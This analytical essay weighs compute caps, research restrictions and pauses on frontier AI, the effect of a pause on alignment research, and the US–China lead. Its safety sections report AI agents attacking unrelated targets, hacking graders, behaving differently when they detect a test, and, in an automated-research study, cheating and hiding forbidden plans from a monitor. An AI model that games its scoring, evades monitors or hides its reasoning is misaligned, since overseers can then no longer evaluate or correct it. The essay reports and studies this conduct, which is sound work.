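The innovations took more compute than the catalogue shows, because published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later tests that confirm a method works in large models. But researchers under a cap would make do with less, for example by stopping unpromising experiments sooner or running the same chips for longer. The catalogue also omits the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything that happens after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning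 models. It counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for the research group Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) distinguished compute-independent advances, which help even small models, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until a model is large. His team trained a reduced version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters and found that three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of 3.5. Published estimates for the transformer, a compute-dependent advance, were 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson estimated that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He inferred that restricting hardware would slow progress by making the biggest breakthroughs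 harder to find and confirm, but would probably not stop it.

Tom Davidson of Forethought has countered that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford frontier training runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. With only eight chips, researchers might not notice that a method will matter later. For example, multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed to offer little when researchers introduced it in 2019, because the models they tested it on were too small to run short of memory.

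Gundlach and colleagues tested more directly whether algorithmic gains depend on scale. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to perform as well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a series of sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Because this advantage grew with scale, an unchanged method would have appeared to improve every year simply because developers were using more compute.

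Extrapolating these curves could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of what earlier studies measured as steady improvement in methods was an effect of growing compute, and that part would stop under a fixed cap. However, the extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer trained in these experiments had only 29 million parameters.

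Barnett's findings are compatible with this, because he measured the compute that inventors needed, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute needed to benefit from an invention. The clearest example is the transformer, which accounts for about 72% of the logarithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, though its inventors used only a small fraction of the compute that trained GPT-2. If either of Barnett's caps had been in force in 2017, researchers could still have invented the transformer, but they would have gained little of its advantage until the cap was lifted.

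### If progress follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues went further and argued that algorithmic progress depends on compute so closely that the two slow down together. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of task, in the time it takes a human, that an AI system completes half the time. The research organisation METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the methods. Methods improve according to

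d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ,

where *E* is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After an adjustment period, *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E* in percentage terms. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates in those years, from which the researchers derived

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of *C* + (λ/β) × growth of *E*),

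where γ is a constant. If a company's training compute and experimental compute both grow half as fast, so does its time horizon. Using OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, they forecast that AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029.

The equation implies that a cap's effect depends heavily on which compute it covers. A cap on training runs stops only the growth of *C*. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β, which implies that about half of the growth in time horizon would continue as long as experimental compute kept growing. In an extension of the model where the number of researchers also matters, about a third would continue. Both shares assume that the experiments fit under the cap. If experimental compute also stopped growing, methods would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

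Whitfill and colleagues derived this by assuming that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. Additional researchers, human or AI, would then not speed up progress unless they had more compute for experiments. The assumption rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They acknowledge this and claim accuracy only until such a takeoff begins.

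The paper's experiment does not test that assumption, because it compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the methods are almost the same within each family. Time horizon rose with training compute nearly as predicted, and after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its compute, the fit explained about 95% of the variation. This is fair evidence about the effect of training compute when methods stay the same, but it is no evidence about whether a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could discover better methods.

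### When AI systems do the research

According to *The Closing Window*, a major threat to compute caps is that a model able to do AI research could make rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, which a rule about training runs would not restrict. Whether this progress would be self-reinforcing depends on how far AI labour can replace other inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute used to run the AI systems doing the research, to run experiments, and to train the resulting model. A shortage of any one could hold back the process if the others cannot substitute for it.

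People may also remain a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives an upper limit on research while some tasks still require human labour. If *L* is the amount of human labour and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, then even with unlimited compute, research capacity cannot exceed

*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ, a number below one, measures how easily work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. With σ = 0.5, automating half the tasks raises capacity at most fourfold, and automating 90% raises it at most a hundredfold. The limit disappears as automation becomes complete. A cap might therefore hold up fairly well against partly automated research and then fail quickly.

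According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that a software-driven takeoff is not possible if the necessary experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. A compute cap stops the largest runs from growing, so experiments that had to keep pace with them would stop growing too, and the same chips would remain sufficient. This bottleneck might prevent a takeoff in an unrestricted industry, but it is less reliable under a cap that covers only large runs.

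Estimates of how close the feedback is to sustaining itself also differ. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculated from the data available in September 2026 that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the same month, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also placed existing gains below that threshold, but judged that newer systems were probably approaching it. In the calibration used in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), research with the same compute is ten times as fast when AI outperforms top human experts in every field as when it can only automate engineering work. A tenfold increase would make the rates in the table above badly out of date, even without an explosion.

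### How better methods add to a hardware backlog

An algorithmic overhang is the set of better methods that developers find under a compute cap but can fully use only when larger training runs resume. It excludes methods that work well in small models, because developers would use those at once, and the danger they bring would arrive while the cap was still in force. The previous section's estimate of a 32,000-fold jump depended on the mistaken assumption that three years of better methods would be useless until the cap ended.

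Suppose that methods improve threefold a year during a three-year cap, for a total gain of 27, and that half of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, works only in larger training runs. Models would then improve by a factor of √27 ≈ 5.2 under the cap, and by another factor of 5.2 once larger runs resumed. If spending on chips had stayed level and their price-performance had improved 2.3 times, effective compute would jump by 2.3 × 5.2 ≈ 12 when the cap ended. If the stock of chips had grown fivefold each year, it would jump by 125 × 5.2 ≈ 650. At an ordinary growth rate of fifteenfold a year (five times as much compute and three times better methods), these jumps equal about 11 months and 2.4 years of progress. Hardware alone would account for about four months of the first jump and 1.8 years of the second.

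The two overhangs multiply only if developers can apply the new methods to the extra chips immediately. Barnett expected strong caps to push researchers towards methods for low-compute models, which may improve large training runs less. Developers would also have to test which ideas from several years of capped research still worked at scale. The gains from separate methods also don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested individually, including the switch to transformers, the total gain was 7.9-fold, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7-fold.

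### A six-week delay that costs three days

In November 2026, Anthropic provided a small real example of delaying a large training run while research continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project's model of AI development predicts such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought this was a slight underestimate.

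If the estimate is about right, the developer recovers about 94% of the lost time, probably because researchers spend the six weeks improving the methods for the delayed run, with help from their existing AI systems. Restricting research has a much larger effect in the same model. Anthropic's planned 14-day waiting period is only a third as long as the pretraining delay, but if it applied throughout the takeoff, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

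Tech Trenches complained that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or could confirm the six weeks, and that the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October. But if such a delay changes the arrival of dangerous models by only a few days, the change in timing can hardly do much good or harm. The delay's value depends on whether the security and alignment work improves, which the two-to-three-day figure does not measure.

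### Lowering the cap

A regulator who wants to hold capability steady can lower the cap as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years. If they become sixteen times as efficient each year, it would have to fall to about 2 × 10²⁰, less than researchers used to train GPT-2. Since nobody knows the true rate, the regulator would have to test models regularly and adjust the cap, or set it low enough to leave a wide margin.

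The second problem identified in *The Closing Window* is that dangerous training eventually becomes possible on hardware too small for anyone to monitor. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, published by MIRI) allows clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Running at half their full speed, these chips would need almost four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After four years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, they could train an equally capable model in under three weeks. Regulators would then have to track much smaller groups of chips, at greater cost and with more intrusion into ordinary computing.

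Lowering the cap also makes a compute overhang worse. If the chip stock grows fivefold each year while the cap falls to a third of its level, the ratio of available to permitted compute grows fifteenfold each year. Hardly any of this progress improves models while the cap holds, but all of it becomes available if the cap collapses. This is a strong reason to combine a falling cap with limits on chips or research.

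### Restricting research

Lifland favours caps on research compute. How much they would slow progress depends on how much the pace of research changes with compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the pace rises with the square root of research compute, so a company that had to give up three quarters of its research compute would still advance half as fast. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats a similar relationship as reassuring, because American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect. The same relationship means that a cap has to be very tight to slow research by much.

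The MIRI draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones unrestricted. The parties can change these thresholds later. Some models from 2025 used only four or five times the upper limit, so if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers could train equally capable models within the limit in about a year and a half. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett judged that any halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some restriction of this kind.

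Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would have considerable drawbacks. It would give up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, cause losses for industry and financial markets, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. The ban on research would also be hard to confine to dangerous models, because a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train usually does the same for a harmless one. Barnett wants the rules to cover only research that increases general capabilities, but many improvements in the 2025 catalogue, such as faster ways to do the same mathematics, would help almost any model.

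Enforcement would rely on tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Barnett notes that fairly few people can advance the frontier, so it would be hard to recruit many of them for a hidden project without anyone noticing. Some researchers could still move to countries that refuse to take part, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. Rules about human researchers would also lose most of their effect once AI systems could do the research themselves.

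## Would safety research stall without new frontier models?

Alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, now relies heavily on experiments with real models, and a pause would stop the supply of new ones. Belrose argued that a pause would worsen this research because nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so engineers need a feedback loop in which they observe how a system behaves, choose a correction and apply it. She thought a pause at GPT-4 would break the loop because developers could already align that model fairly well.

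She also argued that alignment research had gone badly when researchers had no capable models to study, and that it is almost inseparable from capabilities research. She therefore expected a pause to bring a "winter" in which plausible but false ideas became orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them, though she accepted that researchers would still do some good work.

### The years before GPT-3

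Belrose described the period before GPT-3's release in 2020 as the last "pause". Researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and ran occasional toy experiments in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. MIRI, which led the theoretical work, later admitted its efforts had failed. Belrose thought the field might even have done harm by spreading misleading ideas about how advanced AI would behave.

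But Belrose's main example of later progress, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came out of those years. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Paul Christiano and his colleagues demonstrated the method in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, so it was one of the toy experiments. Its full value became clear only with large language models, as Belrose's argument would predict, but researchers already had the method when those models arrived. Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

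The comparison with a pause is also inexact, because a pause would not take away the models that already exist. Alignment researchers in 2016 had no general-purpose model to experiment on. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4, and one in late 2026 would leave them with agents able to break into another company's computers.

### What GPT-4 could not reveal

In 2023 Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned. She called a model aligned if it tried to do what its operator wanted. She did not count jailbreaks (prompts that manipulate a model into giving harmful answers) as evidence of misalignment, because even a well-meaning human assistant can be manipulated.

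That defence does not cover the failures of 2026. Nobody tricked OpenAI's agents into attacking Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

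This last observation undermines one of Belrose's reasons for optimism. She had argued that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, is almost impossible to trick because it acts on everything inside the model. If a model were secretly planning to kill someone, in her view, gradient descent would almost surely make the plan less likely. But gradient descent adjusts parameters to improve a score, so it would not tend to remove cheating that is hidden well enough to score as high as honest work. One of her readers raised a similar objection at the time, saying that researchers could not reliably distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere from one that had learned to behave well only in its training environment.

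By 2026, evaluating models accurately had become difficult in practice. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra, a new OpenAI model, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Belrose's feedback loop starts with an accurate evaluation of behaviour, so a stronger model can weaken the loop by being harder to evaluate, even though it gives researchers more to study.

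GPT-4's good behaviour was therefore poor evidence that the same methods would work on its successors. Amodei says the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The record supports Belrose on this point, since researchers limited to GPT-4 would have had little chance to observe the failures that matter most now. It gives much less support to continuing at full speed. Christiano thinks nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes, and researchers who discover a fault need time to repair it before a more capable model arrives with the same one.

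### How much is left to learn from existing models?

Suppose that each year researchers learn half of what remains to be learned from a model. They would have learned roughly 29% of the total after six months, 75% after two years and 97% after five. A delay would be very useful at first, but eventually they would need a new model. Nobody has measured the real rate. Belrose's view implies that researchers had little left to learn about alignment from GPT-4, whereas Amodei calls the models of 2026 an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

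Amodei has an obvious interest in a plan under which his company keeps training models, but his word is not the only support for the claim that existing models are understudied. Researchers still cannot explain how the models work inside. In a 2025 essay, Amodei called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology and wrote that AI as a whole was ahead of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He wants to spend extra time on interpretability and several other areas, which the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists as "operational excellence", alignment, and more testing and evaluation.

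Some of the most urgent safety work does not need a new model. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano wants to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Christiano fears that if a company held back a very powerful model for safety reasons, the model or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. He also thinks that current methods of risk assessment and governance might not detect when development was going wrong. Companies and governments could improve security, risk assessment and governance during a pause.

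Supporters of slowing disagree about how much the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would achieve. Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and says making the risk very small would take many years. If he is right, Belrose's objection becomes more serious, because researchers would learn all they could from a fixed set of models well before the slowdown ended. A long slowdown that let capabilities rise gradually would avoid this better than a long halt.

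Like Stein-Perlman, the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is worth more when AI is close to dangerous capability levels, and it adds that by then, smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. The project thereby concedes part of Belrose's case, since its view implies that an extra year with GPT-4 would have been worth less than one with its successors.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

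*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that safety work can proceed on existing models. In it, agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked as alignment researchers, trying to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, jailbreaks, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

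Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results. They could not use benchmark data or train the small model to imitate a stronger one, and a separate monitor read their code to enforce this.

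On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that improved from 60% to 70% would have closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed across three to five benchmarks. This mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by fixing a narrow version of the problem. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

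For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the improvements were partial. In tests on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' winning method was the best of about 150, so luck probably inflated its score. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose what to measure,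 agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

An early follow-up used a model close to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the score probably overstates its success.

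These experiments show that researchers can make measurable progress on known problems without waiting for a stronger model. The researchers could have run the main experiment during a pause that began in mid-2026, because the small models and the AI repairing them already existed. They could not have run it if governments had stopped development at GPT-4, so Belrose could fairly cite the study too.

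The method requires a benchmark. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have none, because they are new at the frontier or were too minor in weaker models to measure. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would slow each trial and could leave alignment improving more slowly than capabilities. A pause would not reveal the failures that lack benchmarks, but a slowdown would help with those that take days to appear by giving researchers time for longer trials.

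A monitor also found the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the benchmarks made success fairly easy to check.

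Much alignment research is hard to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems could produce research that looks convincing but contains critical errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next model was safe, whereas they would know if the research had failed to find a solution. Extra time therefore reduces risk only if people use some of it to check the work. The same errors could occur without a slowdown, and reviewers would have less time to find them.

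### Can a pause exempt safety research?

The Future of Life Institute's letter would have exempted safety research, but Belrose doubted that anyone could separate it from capabilities research, because the main advances in alignment had also made models more useful. RLHF, for instance, made ChatGPT possible. She expected governments to require approval for safety projects that might improve capabilities, and thought this would slow those projects the way drug regulation slows medical research.

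How much safety research overlaps with capabilities research depends on the work. Protecting a model's parameters from theft does not make the model more capable. Chen and colleagues' system is harder to classify, because its agents search for methods that raise safety scores but could be used to search for ones that raise programming scores.

The effect on safety research also depends on the form of the slowdown. A cap on large training runs would not affect 30-minute experiments on small models, but a waiting period between training a model and using it could delay safety work that relies on new models. The AI Futures Project suggests a waiting period of about nine months. It would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. Without the exemptions, Opus 4.8 could not have worked as an alignment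 researcher until nine months after its training ended.

The group's main answer is to require publication. Each frontier company would have to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research and publish the results and most of the code, or donate the compute to outside safety organisations. A regulator would then not need to decide whether each experiment counted as safety research, because a company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

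If companies had to publish everything, they would keep their newest methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and the results would be less informative about frontier models. The proposal therefore lets companies withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further exceptions, but the auditors would make sure that companies published any progress on capabilities. The requirement would start at about 5% of compute, which is low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. It could rise to about 25% once the rules were producing useful safety work.

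The group still expects some safety research to improve capabilities. One of its projections gives 70% of compute to outside customers, 25% to published safety research and 5% to capabilities research. It assumes the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute used for capabilities research would. The safety requirement would then double the compute that effectively goes to capabilities, from 5% to 10%. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, capabilities would improve about 1.4 times as fast as without this spillover. That is a considerable speedup, though nobody has measured how large the spillover would be.

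Later proposals from the same group rely more on auditors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and third parties to verify the reports. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a hypothetical example in which a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and nearly triples the share for research on other subjects, including safety, from 4% to 11%. But somebody would again have to decide which experiments belong in which category, and companies would have an incentive to label capabilities work as safety.

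Compulsory publication would also give any new methods to developers in countries that had not slowed down. For this reason, the AI Futures Project would require American companies to publish only their safety research if the United States slowed alone, although it recommends publishing all AI research under an international agreement. How much publication would hurt the United States depends partly on whether Chinese companies would have stolen the methods anyway.

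## Would less careful rivals take the lead?

A developer that slows down alone loses ground to any rival that does not. Critics fear that this would put a less careful developer in front, or bring a rival so close that the leader starts taking less care over safety. The slowdown raises total risk in this way only if the rivals keep going and can do so without the leader's work to learn from. The delay must also be longer than the leader's head start, the rivals must be less careful than the developer they overtake, and the risk of catastrophe must depend on who is ahead.

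### Why a narrower lead could mean less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team does not mind losing to a rival, and at 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

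Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore cuts corners whenever *es* is greater than Δ, and the most safety the leader can afford without being overtaken is

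*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

When enmity between the teams is at its maximum, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 can build an AI with a 60% chance of being safe. If the lead shrinks to 0.3, the chance falls to 30%, and in a tie both teams spend nothing on safety. Halving the enmity raises the chance of safety as much as doubling the lead does.

Both sides can use this result. It supports the fear of a narrow lead, but in the model the leader can use its lead only to slow down and make its AI safer. Slowing is a mistake only if the leader slows so much that the second team is tempted to overtake. The model is also very simple. It has one finish line, teams can become safer only by slowing down, and the second team's capability does not depend on the leader's.

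Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if the United States and China were nearly tied in AI, companies would release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. To secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months, Anthropic wants tighter export controls and action against distillation, and it would profit from both.

### Two companies' conditional promises

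American companies already face this pressure from one another. Rodriguez (2026), of 80,000 Hours, points out that whenever a company holds back for a week, its rivals can release a better model and attract more customers, investors and researchers. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. But if one of them had AI systems that could do all the work of AI research, it might make several months' worth of progress during the same pause.

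Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous AI models, once included a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what rivals did. A rewrite in February 2026 removed that unilateral pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a close race, where the model predicts the least safety, no company has a significant lead, so Anthropic would not be committed to pausing.

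Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent policy, has allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The argument for this is fairly good for misuse, because a criminal who can already use the competitor's model gains little from a second one. It is much weaker for loss of control, because each additional poorly controlled model adds its own chance of disaster.

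These policies show that what a company will do for safety depends on what its rivals do, but not that it would never slow down. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 while this clause was in force. A company that refuses to stop alone may be willing to stop under a rule that binds its competitors, so among American companies the argument favours regulation over slowing alone. But an American rule would not bind companies in China.

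### How far behind are Chinese developers?

The most widely used estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 145 when it came out in November 2025. OpenAI's o3, which developers could use from April, had scored nearly 147, so the Chinese model was about seven months behind. Its score is uncertain by about two points either way. The best American scores rose by about 0.8 points a month between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so a two-point error would change the estimated lag by two or three months. The average is therefore more reliable than any single comparison.

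Estimates from 2026 are mostly close to this. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute compared leading Chinese open-weight models with American ones released four to seven months earlier, and put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate of 4.4 months by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. Later in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a comparison by Epoch that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested the gap might grow to nine months.

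A small difference in scores can amount to a lead of several months, though other reports give the impression that the lead has gone. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, summarised a Stanford University report that put the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. On Epoch's scale, a model 2.7% below a score of 150 would be four points lower, or about five months behind.

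All these figures measure the time since American models were where Chinese models are now. A policy-maker deciding on a slowdown needs to know how long Chinese developers would take to reach today's American level, and the two periods are equal only if progress continues at the same rate. The figures also rely on release dates. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis of what an American slowdown would do to Chinese AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The author adds two months to the lead to account for this, but that number is a personal guess.

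### How much of China's progress depends on American models?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute, it calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese developers close about 6.5 months of that gap through distillation, a figure it calibrated against limited evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, which is close to the lag Epoch measured.

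One can roughly reproduce the 13 months from the growth rates in *From AGI to ASI*. If effective compute grows 11-fold a year, the frontier takes

ln 16 / ln 11 ≈ 1.16 years,

or about 14 months, to grow 16-fold. This treats both countries as using equally good methods. If one counts only the growth in training compute, at fivefold a year, the same advantage is worth about 21 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written when the estimated advantage was tenfold, converts that into one to two years.

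The choice matters because the benefit from following the leader is the lead that compute alone should give minus the observed lag. That benefit is about six months if the compute lead is 13 months, and 14 months if it is 21. Rodriguez, in *China’s AI runs on American chips*, compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. This fits IFP's figures, since fourfold is half of 16-fold on a logarithmic scale and so would account for 6.5 months of the 13-month lead. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

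Distillation is especially useful to followers because American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model finds solutions by trial and error that takes a lot of compute. A follower can train on the finished solutions. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Distillation therefore works well with full access to a much stronger model, but this test didn't measure how much a Chinese company gains from the answers it can extract from a rival that is trying to stop it.

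Nathan Lambert is more sceptical in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects). He thinks that most distillation is routine processing of existing data, and that the campaigns Anthropic exposed in February 2026 had very mixed effects. Moonshot attributes the gains of its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture and denies that they came from distillation. Interconnected argues that independent Chinese developers distil because they lack good data, whereas developers inside large technology firms can use data from the rest of the business and would lose less if they could no longer distil.

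Distillation is only one kind of fast-following. ChinaTalk lists others, including copying efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, reading about promising techniques, stealing secrets, and buying specialised training data months later for a fraction of the price. The author therefore suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months in total, but does not calculate how much more. Followers also benefit from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited information.

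### What happens if the leader stops?

Let *G* be the gap, in months of progress at the old pace, and let *f* and *l* be the follower's and the leader's new speeds as a share of that pace. The follower draws level after

*G* / (*f* − *l*) months.

A seven-month gap closes in seven months if the leader halts and the follower keeps its pace. If the follower's pace halves because it has nobody to follow, the gap takes 14 months to close. A leader that slows down without stopping has much longer:

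| Leader's new pace | Follower at full pace | Follower at three quarters | Follower at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| Half | 14 months | 28 months | never |
| Three quarters | 28 months | never | never |

The AI Futures Project assumes that the US leads China by four to eight months, and expects China to catch up about a year after an American halt. This implies that Chinese developers would advance at between a third and two thirds of their present pace.

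IFP's figures give a similar range. Chinese researchers would need about 6.5 months to reach the level at which the Americans stopped if they can build on everything they have already copied, or the full 13 months if they first have to learn to reproduce it on their own. The extreme version of the second case is hard to believe, because a distilled model keeps its abilities after the supply of new answers ends.

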